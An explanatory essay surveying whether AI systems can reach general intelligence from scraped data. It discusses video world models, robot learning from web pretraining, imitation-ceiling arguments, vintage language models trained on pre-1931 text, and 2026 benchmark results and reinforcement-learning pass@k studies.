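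*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included three of the researchers behind Physics-IQ, reported a more optimistic result. The group gave Google's video model Veo 3 an image and an instruction, and judged whether the resulting video solved the task, generating 18,384 videos in all. Veo 3 could outline objects, show which things float, and take apart a pile in a plausible order, although nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. It could also solve mazes by generating a video in which a red circle slid along the path to a green one. It solved 78% of five-by-five mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier.

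Success within ten attempts is a lenient standard, because a model can reach 78% even if only one in seven single attempts succeeds. Rewording the instruction also changed scores, by as much as 64 percentage points on one set of symmetry puzzles. These results are therefore consistent with low scores on Physics-IQ, which requires a close match to one particular outcome.

The success is also hard to credit to video alone. The public version of Veo uses a language model to rewrite each instruction, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. But they found that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the image. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) reports progress on a similar range of tasks and notes that current video models are also trained on language.

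### Why models learned more from text

Text produced capable general systems before video did, which is surprising given how much video there is. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) noted in *Position* that video contains physical information that is hard to put into words, yet video models were still used mostly for entertainment, while language models had changed how people work. In June 2025, the roboticist Sergey Levine proposed an explanation for why text came first.

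In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), Levine suggests that language models came to resemble human minds by learning from the traces that human thought leaves in text, and so built "a crude copy of human cognitive processes". They got people's concepts without having to discover how people acquired them. Raw video doesn't offer the same shortcut, because a model has to find useful concepts in it for itself. If language models had instead learned about the world much as people do, their learning method should also work on video.

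He gave Patel a related explanation in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. If a camera points at a street, a model could improve its predictions of the video by learning how pedestrians behave, but it could also do so by learning about the clouds, and it could spend a long time on them before it got to the pedestrians. Text has less of this problem because writers have already picked out "those bits that we as humans care about".

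The explanation fits the weakness of text-trained models on movement, which people mostly do without describing it. It also implies that a model able to explain why a bridge collapsed may have learned from engineers' reasoning rather than worked out mechanics from scattered facts about bridges. The difference may not matter much for desk work, since people also learn most of their engineering from other engineers. It matters more in situations that nobody has thought through in writing.

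But there are other possible explanations besides Levine's. Video takes far more computing power to process than text, pixel prediction may be a poor training method, and vision may need more data. The Decoder describes experiments in which researchers at Meta and New York University trained models on text, images and video together from the start. They call text a lossy compression of reality, and their paper, *Beyond Language Modeling*, reports that vision needs considerably more data than language. If so, video models could still catch up by the same route that language models took.

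### Predicting summaries instead of pixels

LeCun blames the training method. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of a scene instead of its pixels.

1. An encoder f turns the visible part of a video, x, into a list of numbers f(x).
2. A second encoder f̄ does the same for the hidden or future part, y.
3. A predictor g receives f(x), along with information about which part is missing, and estimates f̄(y).
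4. Training reduces the difference between the estimate and f̄(y). No step reconstructs pixels.

Training could easily make every prediction perfect by having both encoders give the same numbers for every video, but the representation would then be useless. One common remedy is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first instead of adjusting it directly to reduce the error.

To make the system useful for planning, engineers also give the predictor an action a, such as a movement of a robot's arm:

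loss = ‖g(f(x), a) − f̄(y)‖.

A robot can then receive a picture of the goal, predict the results of many sequences of actions, and choose the sequence whose predicted result has a representation closest to that of the goal. It carries out the first action, looks again, and repeats the process.

Actions matter because ordinary video mixes their effects together. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, presents choosing actions and predicting their consequences as two parts of one probability distribution. If h is what has happened so far and o is what comes next, then a model that only watches learns

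P(o | h) = Σ P(a | h) P(o | h, a),

where the sum covers all the actions that someone might take. Suppose 90% of wobbling cyclists steer into the fall and 95% of those stay up, while only 5% of the others do. A model that can't tell from the film how each rider steered learns that 86% of wobbles end well. To plan, it needs the 95% and the 5% separately. If the handlebars are clearly visible, a model can learn some of this from film.

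V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was still there, is the best-known test of his design. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video with no information about actions, which is about 60 times as many hours as the four-year-old in LeCun's argument has been awake. Meta then added an action-conditioned predictor and trained it on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. Without further training, the system controlled arms in two laboratories absent from its data, and Meta reported that it successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time.

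This is strong evidence that watching video can greatly reduce the amount of robot data needed for a simple task. But the tasks were short, and the robot needed pictures of its goals, including pictures of intermediate goals for the longer tasks. It was also sensitive to the camera's position. On three tests of physical reasoning that Meta released at the same time, people scored between 85% and 95%, and the leading models, including V-JEPA 2, scored well below that. A revised version, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points, its developers reported in March 2026.

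V-JEPA 2 can also improve the videos that other models make. In a method called WMReward, a video model generates several continuations, and V-JEPA 2 helps pick those in which events unfold as it predicts. This raised the Physics-IQ score of NVIDIA's model from 43.8 to 48.9 when the model started from an image, and from 59.7 to 63.4 when it started from a clip. So V-JEPA 2 had evidently learned something about physical events that the video model did not reliably apply.

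LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to develop this approach. The funding shows investors' confidence but isn't evidence that the approach leads to general intelligence. Quartz describes world models as a side bet for the industry and says the largest investments still go to companies that build language models, so LeCun's approach has not been tested on a comparable scale.

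*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* agrees with LeCun that pixel-perfect reconstruction shouldn't be the goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to check what a representation has lost. An encoder that ignores the pattern on a carpet might also ignore a thin film of water on it, which a walking robot needs to notice. The Shanghai team conclude that only testing can show how much reconstruction matters.

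### The case for internet video

The Shanghai team also argue that a model meant to understand the physical world almost has to start with internet data, because no other source has examples of so many objects, places and events. They don't expect any fleet of robots to produce as much manipulation data in the foreseeable future. Internet video shows that objects persist when they pass out of sight, that cloth folds where wood would not, and that one event causes another, even though nobody planned to record these regularities.

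This argument is about what data is available, not whether it is sufficient. The team acknowledges that a fixed dataset may never include the most important events in a physical system, such as rare and dangerous faults. Their case also depends on video rather than text and still images.

A small amount of data with recorded actions can make a large amount of video more useful. In 2022, OpenAI hired people to play the video game Minecraft for about 2,000 hours and recorded their key presses and mouse movements. It used the recordings to train a model to infer which action a player had taken between one frame and the next. Zhu calls this kind of model an inverse dynamics model. OpenAI then used it to label about 70,000 hours of gameplay video from the web, and a second model learned to play by imitating the labelled videos.

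Actions are unusually easy to infer from Minecraft videos because nearly every key press has a visible effect, whereas the hands of someone kneading dough hide each other. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, says that researchers cannot track hands and objects in ordinary video precisely enough for robots to learn reliably from the results. He does not expect anyone to solve this in the foreseeable future.

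### From the web to a robot's hands

Robots offer a practical test of what web data contribute, because many engineers now build robot controllers from models already trained on web data. In an early example, RT-2 (2023), Google DeepMind took a vision-language model and wrote each movement of a robot's arm as a short string of numbers, so that the model could learn to produce movements in the same way as text. The robot data came from about 130,000 demonstrations that 13 robots recorded over 17 months.

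On tasks with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded about 62% of the time. An earlier and much smaller model, RT-1, trained on the same robot data without the web pretraining, succeeded 32% of the time. The developers also varied the training of RT-2 itself:

| Size and training | Success in unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters, robot data only | 9% |
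| 5 billion, web pretraining, then robot data | 42% |
| 5 billion, web pretraining, then robot and web data together | 44% |
| 55 billion, web pretraining, then robot data | 52% |
| 55 billion, web pretraining, then robot and web data together | 63% |

The first row exaggerates the benefit of web data, since a network that large can't learn much from so few demonstrations. RT-1's 32% is a fairer baseline, and web pretraining still roughly doubled that success rate. It mostly improved the robot's understanding of what to do. RT-2 could follow instructions about objects that appeared in none of its demonstrations, but its developers found that web data did not teach it any new movements.

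Levine's company, Physical Intelligence (not the Shanghai team of the same name), builds on the same idea. He told Patel that its model starts from Gemma, an open language model from Google, and adds a vision encoder and a module for movement. When told to clean a kitchen, the model may first write out a smaller step, such as picking up a dish. The movement module then generates a smooth sequence of motor commands, because written tokens are too coarse and slow for delicate work.

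The company trained its first model, π0, on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. For its next model, π0.5, it collected about 400 hours from mobile robots in around 100 homes and combined them with web data and recordings from other robots. Robots running π0.5 could do chores, such as putting dishes in a sink, in homes that were not in the training data. When the developers left out the web data, the robot did about as well on the chores overall but was worse at finding unfamiliar objects by name. Leaving out the data from other robots reduced its performance on the chores more. Web data thus helped the robot to recognize objects and data from other robots helped it to handle them, which fits the results for RT-2.

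People can do some of the remaining teaching in words. Levine said that once π0.5 was good enough, his team could improve it by standing beside it and telling it what to do next, without steering its arms. The models also combine skills in ways that nobody planned. A robot that accidentally picked up two T-shirts put one back in the bin before folding the other, and it did the same whenever someone dropped an extra item on the table. But the models don't automatically use what they learned from the web. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that models of this type sometimes ignore the instruction when they act.

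Nobody knows how much robot data a general-purpose robot would need. Goldberg estimated in August 2025 that a person would take roughly 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest dataset from remotely controlled robots amounted to about one year. Levine compared his company's data with the datasets used for multimodal training and estimated a much smaller difference, of one to two orders of magnitude.

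Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because it assumes that people keep collecting data at the same rate. If they collected one year's worth this year and doubled the amount every year, they would close the gap in about 17 years. Collection has already sped up a great deal. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist AI said that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data, or about 31 years. The comparison also assumes that a robot must learn as much from its own data as a language model learns from the web, but much of what RT-2 and π0.5 learn about objects and instructions comes from web pretraining.

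The quality and variety of the data matter as well as the number of hours. Simulators can produce any amount of data, but according to Goldberg they work well for robots that fly or walk and badly for robots that handle objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. He prefers data from robots that already do useful work. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. An MIT LIDS announcement for one of his talks gives the total as 200,000 hours. Because all of this data comes from sorting packages, it covers many different objects but few tasks.

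Internet video has the opposite strengths. YouTube must hold several times the 35,000 years of video that Goldberg estimates, because its users upload more than 500 hours a minute, which adds up to almost that much every year. Levine thinks that robots will eventually make better use of this footage than a model that only watches. He compares such a model to someone who studies a year of recorded sport and only then finds out that they have to play tennis. Someone who knew about the tennis from the start would learn far more from the same recordings.

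## Whether a model can go beyond what its sources knew

A robot can discover things that nobody has filmed or written down by trying a movement and seeing what happens. A language model that learns only from the web can't experiment this way, and people wrote almost all the text it learns from. A common argument is that it can therefore at best equal those people. Research is one of the things people do, so a model that could never go beyond its sources would fall short of general intelligence even in the narrow sense.

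### The imitation ceiling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a simple version of this argument. Suppose k people answer the same questions, and R(fᵢ) is the average score of person i. A model that has learned their habits perfectly gives each answer as often as the group does, so its score is the group's average:

R(model) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ).

A group's average score can't be higher than its best score. The proof allows unlimited data and any network, so a larger model would not help. But it assumes that everyone answers every question equally often and that the model picks answers at random in the proportions it has learned.

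In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. If a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, the writer only had to multiply, but a model has to factor each product to predict what comes next. Scientists run an experiment before writing up its results, but a model has to predict the results without running it. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has reached human level, much as the cellular automaton experiments rewarded a predictor for learning more than the generator contained.

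Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Some readers objected that this compares a task with a level of ability. Calculating digits of pi is also a task without a human ceiling, but that doesn't show how far a particular learner will get. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that optimizing a system for such a task doesn't guarantee it will stop at human competence. This is right, but it is a claim about what training rewards, and a model may not learn everything that training rewards. For example, nobody expects a language model to learn to factor large numbers from a list of them.

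The proof and Yudkowsky's argument are compatible. A model might be able to identify the best chess move and still give it a probability of only 40%, because 40% of players choose it. To get better play from the model, someone has to ask it for something other than a typical move.

### Outvoting the sources

The usual way to do this is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. If p(y) is the learned probability of answer y and τ is the temperature, the model chooses y with probability

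q(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ).

At a temperature of 1, the model copies the group. Near 0, it almost always gives the most common answer, like taking a vote. Whether the vote helps depends on how people's mistakes are distributed. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position. That move wins the vote if the other 60% are spread evenly over ten bad moves, but loses if they all choose the same one.

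| Temperature | Chance of the best move if the errors differ | Chance if everyone makes the same error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on written records of online chess games, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at around 1500. The first model was therefore about 500 rating points above the best players it had learned from. A player with that advantage would normally be expected to score about 95% in a match.

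The third model did not outplay the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes random blunders, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000 players. In positions common enough to compare, the stronger players' moves were also less varied, so a vote among them could correct less. The method can remove mistakes that differ from player to player, but it can't supply an idea that none of them had. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that models can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

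A model can also outdo each of its sources by knowing whom to believe. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people and places and had simulated experts write about it. When each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts but made different mistakes, a model trained on their writing got more than 80% right. In another experiment, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model still became almost perfect, provided the experts wrote mostly about what they knew. For two experts a and b, the condition is

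E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's score on a question and g is the share of the writing on that question that comes from that expert. The web probably meets this condition for contract law, which lawyers write about more than other people do. It may not for a popular health scare.

The third experiment comes closer to discovery. One expert might know who wrote a book and another where that author was born, so neither alone could say where the book's author was born. The 1-billion-parameter model had learned the individual facts almost perfectly. It had also seen 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. On questions that required facts from two experts, it scored 34%. Guessing from which names tend to occur together would have scored 20%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step raised its score to over 60%.

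So the model had memorized everything it needed and still usually failed to combine two facts internally. This was a failure of extraction, and a fairly easy remedy removed much of it. A model that can combine facts could in principle find a connection between two fields whose specialists don't read each other's papers. But Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model learns to do something none of its sources could do.

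### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a test of that harder kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The News' *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports him saying that a system that passed would be AGI. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) still listed the test as his criterion in October.

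The modern web contains thousands of explanations of general relativity, so testing a model trained on it can't show that the model would have thought of the theory. Any test of originality on a current model has this problem. The cutoff date solves it by keeping such explanations out of the training data.

The test is also less of a leap from nothing than it sounds. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity. He had also argued in print that gravity and acceleration have the same effects in a small enough region, and that gravity should therefore bend light. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. General relativity accounts for the difference exactly. The extra turn in each orbit, in radians, is

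Δφ = 6πGM / (c² a (1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e are the size and elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to about 5 × 10⁻⁷ radians an orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. A model that derived this formula from text written before 1912 would leave little room for argument about whether it had found the theory.

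In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model can't invent the assumptions Einstein started from, though it might plausibly prove their consequences if someone supplied them. He reasons that there were too few observations for anyone to generalize from, and that the assumptions couldn't be deduced because deduction starts from premises. He thinks inventing them depends on simulating physical situations, and he looks to world models trained on several kinds of data to provide this ability.

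But Einstein had a motive that didn't depend on new observations. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. Both theories were in print, so a reader could have noticed the conflict from published work alone. Einstein did describe imagining a man in free fall who doesn't feel his own weight, which supports Zahavy's emphasis on simulation, but that thought can also be written in a sentence. Zahavy's argument rests on one historical episode rather than an experiment, and it doesn't settle whether a model could learn to make such leaps from the many accounts of other people making them.

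Elon Musk objected that the test sets the bar far too high, according to a Greek article, *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Einstein was an extreme exception, so a machine that matched him would be superintelligent. Failing the test would therefore be weak evidence that a model lacks general intelligence, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed it too. Hassabis doesn't claim that text alone will be enough to pass. In HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he describes models like Gemini as a map of how the world works, to be combined with the kind of planning that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used.

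### A model from 1930

Several groups have trained vintage models, which learn only from text published before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Nick Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, which its makers believed was the largest such model in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. The team also trained a modern twin on web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computing power.

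Hassabis's test won't work on talkie, because general relativity was already 15 years old by 1930. But talkie can be tested on later developments, and the most revealing experiment so far uses programming. The team gave talkie and other vintage models a few random examples of programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991, then asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The vintage models did far worse than their modern twins, which had been trained on code from the web, although larger training runs slowly improved the vintage models' results.

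All their correct programs were a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus.

The team takes this as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions. It may be, but allowing 100 attempts weakens the evidence. A model that copied the example and had a 1% chance of making that change by luck on each try would have a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries. The steady improvement with scale is more interesting than any single solution, since luck wouldn't obviously improve with training. Even so, the examples in the prompt gave talkie information that no text from 1930 contained, so the experiment tests how well old text prepares a model to learn something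 new.

On standard tests, the twin did better overall, but the two models were similar at understanding language and handling numbers. This suggests that these basic skills don't depend on anything peculiar to the web. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge.

The team also measured talkie's surprise at later history, in bits per byte of text, using almost 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Foreseeing events would lower a model's surprise, but so would merely recognizing the names and vocabulary, and the average doesn't separate the two. The slow rise at first may also have a less impressive explanation.

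Talkie can give some facts from after its cutoff date. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation. The 13-billion version can give some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get in when a library records the wrong date for a book, or when a modern editor has added an introduction to an old one. The team filtered the text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but the filter would have to be almost perfect to keep them all out. At 500 tokens a page, talkie's 260 billion training tokens amount to 520 million pages. If one page in a million slipped through, the training data would include about 500 pages written after the cutoff.

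Modern AI systems are another possible source of leaks. The team used Anthropic's Claude models to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. They admit that this shaped talkie's behaviour in ways that don't belong to 1930. Current systems for transcribing scanned pages also tend to insert modern facts. In *Introducing talkie*, a note on the release, Willison (2026) notes that anyone can download the models but that the training text was not yet available, so outsiders could not search it for leaks.

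### What a success or failure would show

Michael Hla's experiments are closer to Hassabis's question. He trained one model on text from before 1900 and gave it the observations that had led physicists to relativity and quantum theory. A later version, published as *GPT-1905* under the username mhla, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1905, the year of Einstein's papers on special relativity and the light quantum. The published description includes measures of how well it predicts text but no physics results. As far as is publicly known, no vintage model has worked out either theory in a form physicists would accept.

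That is weak evidence about what the old text contains. Llama 3, a large model from 2024, trained on 375 times as many tokens as GPT-1905. GPT-1905 can also take in only 2,048 tokens at once, about four pages, so a long derivation wouldn't fit. Poor transcription also wastes much of its training text. The talkie team found that, for a given amount of computing power, a model trained on pages transcribed by conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same pages typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

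A useful control would be a model of the same size trained on modern text and asked to derive general relativity from its premises. If that model can't follow the argument even after training on textbooks about it, the vintage model's failure is due to its size, not to gaps in its training text. Einstein published his early papers in German, and both talkie and GPT-1905 were trained almost entirely on English, so even a corpus with the right cutoff could lack the most useful pages.

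Larger models would make a failure more informative. Levine and colleagues planned to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared by October. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is far weaker than current systems. If a vintage model of that size also failed, one could still argue that this kind of learner, unlike Einstein, needs more text than people had written by 1911.

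A success would be much stronger evidence, since it would show both that the old text contained enough information and that a real learner could extract it. But two other explanations would have to be ruled out. Later knowledge might have leaked into the training data, since general relativity fits on a page and a single misdated encyclopedia could supply it. The examiner might also have helped. Journals had printed an enormous number of measurements by 1900, and a person who gives the model the few that turned out to matter has already made part of the discovery. An examiner who knows the later theory may also read it into the model's answer. If a model trained on old books wrote that light consists of particles, it might be anticipating Einstein or repeating Newton, who had said something similar two centuries earlier. Asking for a number, such as Mercury's 43 arcseconds, leaves less room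 for interpretation, but only if the prompt doesn't mention that the number needs explaining.

### New mathematics

The strongest evidence that AI systems can produce knowledge their sources lacked comes from mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The company had claimed in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with the same model. The Next Web reported that the manuscripts include a result about where the Riemann zeta function cannot be zero, a question closely tied to the prime numbers.

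Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a hidden logical gap in these is very unlikely. Mathematicians still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that nobody had proved it before. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and human referees will need much longer than a few weeks to read them.

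If even a modest share of OpenAI's results are both correct and new, then at least a complete AI system can go beyond its sources in mathematics. But scraped data alone may not have made this possible. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model for proofs that pass a computer's check, and they can run the finished model many times on one problem and keep the best attempt. OpenAI's results don't show whether or how much these methods contributed.

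Missing information also matters least in mathematics, where the axioms are already online. General relativity, by contrast, didn't follow from anything in print in 1911. The Greek article on Hassabis's test says that the Navier–Stokes result would not pass it. The article quotes an essay in *The Books' Journal*, which argues that these systems find the needle after someone else has built the haystack. In this case, people had posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before any AI system worked on it.

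Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, could help to show how much a model gains from its sources and how much from practice. Researchers could train one on mathematics up to 1930, let it practise on proofs that a computer can check, and see which later theorems it reaches. One such theorem is Kurt Gödel's result that arithmetic is incomplete, which he published in 1931, a few months after the cutoff for the vintage model talkie.

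## What the strongest systems show, and how much of it comes from scraped data

In 2026, AI systems reached human level on tests that every earlier model had failed. But developers train these systems on far more than scraped data, so it is unclear from the scores which part of the training was responsible.

### Scores in late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error, then plan a solution. People can solve all the games, but when the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves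 the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

Many reports compared the higher figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol's score came from the standard set-up, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. Memory made a large difference, since Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's software even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

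Astra also learned the games quickly. With OpenAI's software, it did better on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level, and on average it used about half as many actions. It kept track of each game in its own shorthand. When researchers let it run code, it wrote models of the games, including a program that checked its predictions against what happened next. This looks much like a world model in the strong sense, which LeCun says current agents lack. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

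OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, on an earlier version of the problems. It also reports that Epoch AI, which runs the test, now considers it saturated. In software, the research group METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

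Household robots have made no comparable leap. Some can put dishes in the sink of an unfamiliar home, but none can be left to run a household. The record therefore supports general intelligence in the narrow sense much better than in the broad sense. Brown University reported that in April LeCun called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS". Astra's scores came five months later, but none of them measures the physical skills he usually has in mind. Even if Astra did count as generally intelligent, a critic could still say that its intelligence came from practice as well as from scraped data.

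### Which data deserve the credit

OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Developers commonly add several kinds of data to what they scrape:

| Added data | What it can supply that web pages may lack |
|---|---|
| People's ratings of answers | Which of two plausible answers people find more useful |
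| Work bought from experts | How a specialist gets through a task that nobody has written up |
| Text generated by other models | Clearer or more varied versions of what those models know |
| Reinforcement learning | The results of the model's own attempts |

Scale AI, which sells data made by people, says that it and its contributors played a central role in the current era of AI. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but developers would be unlikely to pay experts for material they could download for free.

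Astra's success therefore doesn't show that scraped data is enough. It doesn't show that scraped data is insufficient either, because the additions may mainly have helped the model use what it had already learned from the web. Comparing the same model before and after one stage of training can show whether that stage taught it something new or helped it use what it already knew. Researchers have made this comparison mostly for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

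### One attempt or many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models, which had not yet had this training, with versions that had. A base model gets fewer answers right at the first attempt. It may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but rarely use it. To find out which, they gave both models k attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

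pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that scores higher than another when each gets one attempt per problem can score lower when each gets a hundred. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 1%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model's average score | Average score after reinforcement learning |
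|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |

The training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks once, but the model can no longer find a solution that the base model could find with enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Given 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the share of practice problems that the model solved on its first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share it solved within 256 attempts. The base model also assigned high probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success.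 The researchers read its solutions to 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them.

They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at using the reasoning it already has, without adding new reasoning. This supports the view that scraped data is enough, because if the base model could already do everything the trained model does, its pretraining data must have contained what it needed.

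However, pretraining data no longer consists only of ordinary web pages. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on a mixture that was 20% selected mathematics and included FLAN, a collection of tasks rewritten as instructions. A base model's success is therefore only rough evidence of what a model can learn from scraped data alone.

A model can learn new reasoning from another model. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so this result does not show how much each contributed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gain when a teacher helps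 a model with problems it cannot solve alone, and reinforcement learning then consolidates what the model has learned.

### Whether longer training goes further

The best-known opposing result is ProRL (2025), which argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon for new abilities to develop. It trained a small model for longer and on more varied tasks, and periodically reset the reference model that keeps training from drifting too far. ProRL reported that the trained model found solutions the original model could not.

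In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the released ProRL models on about 3,400 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts at some. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the first version answered 28% of questions correctly at the first attempt, against 4% for the starting model. Within 1,024 attempts, however, the starting model solved 40% and ProRL 30%. On three other tasks, including one about colouring a network, ProRL kept its lead for as many attempts as the researchers tried.

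So prolonged training found some new solutions but lost more old ones. But these numbers are weak evidence about scraped data, because ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, suggest that both sides are describing stages of the same process. Early in training, the model mostly produces answers it already favours, so training makes the good ones among them more probable and barely changes the probability of a rare, better answer. Once the favoured answers are almost certain, their probability can hardly rise further. Training can then start to make the rare answer more probable if the model produces it.

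The usual way of training may also waste most of its effort. In each round, a model typically makes eight attempts at a problem. If one succeeds, a reasonable estimate of p is 1/8, and the chance of success within 256 attempts is

1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶,

which differs from 1 by about a thousandth of a trillionth. As Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, further practice on that problem can't noticeably raise its score at 256 attempts, but it continues to narrow the range of answers the model gives. They trained a model for 20 passes through the same problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, first-attempt success on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight, its score at 256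 attempts rose above the base model's. Some problems that the base model had never solved also became solvable during ordinary training, but losses elsewhere hid the gain.

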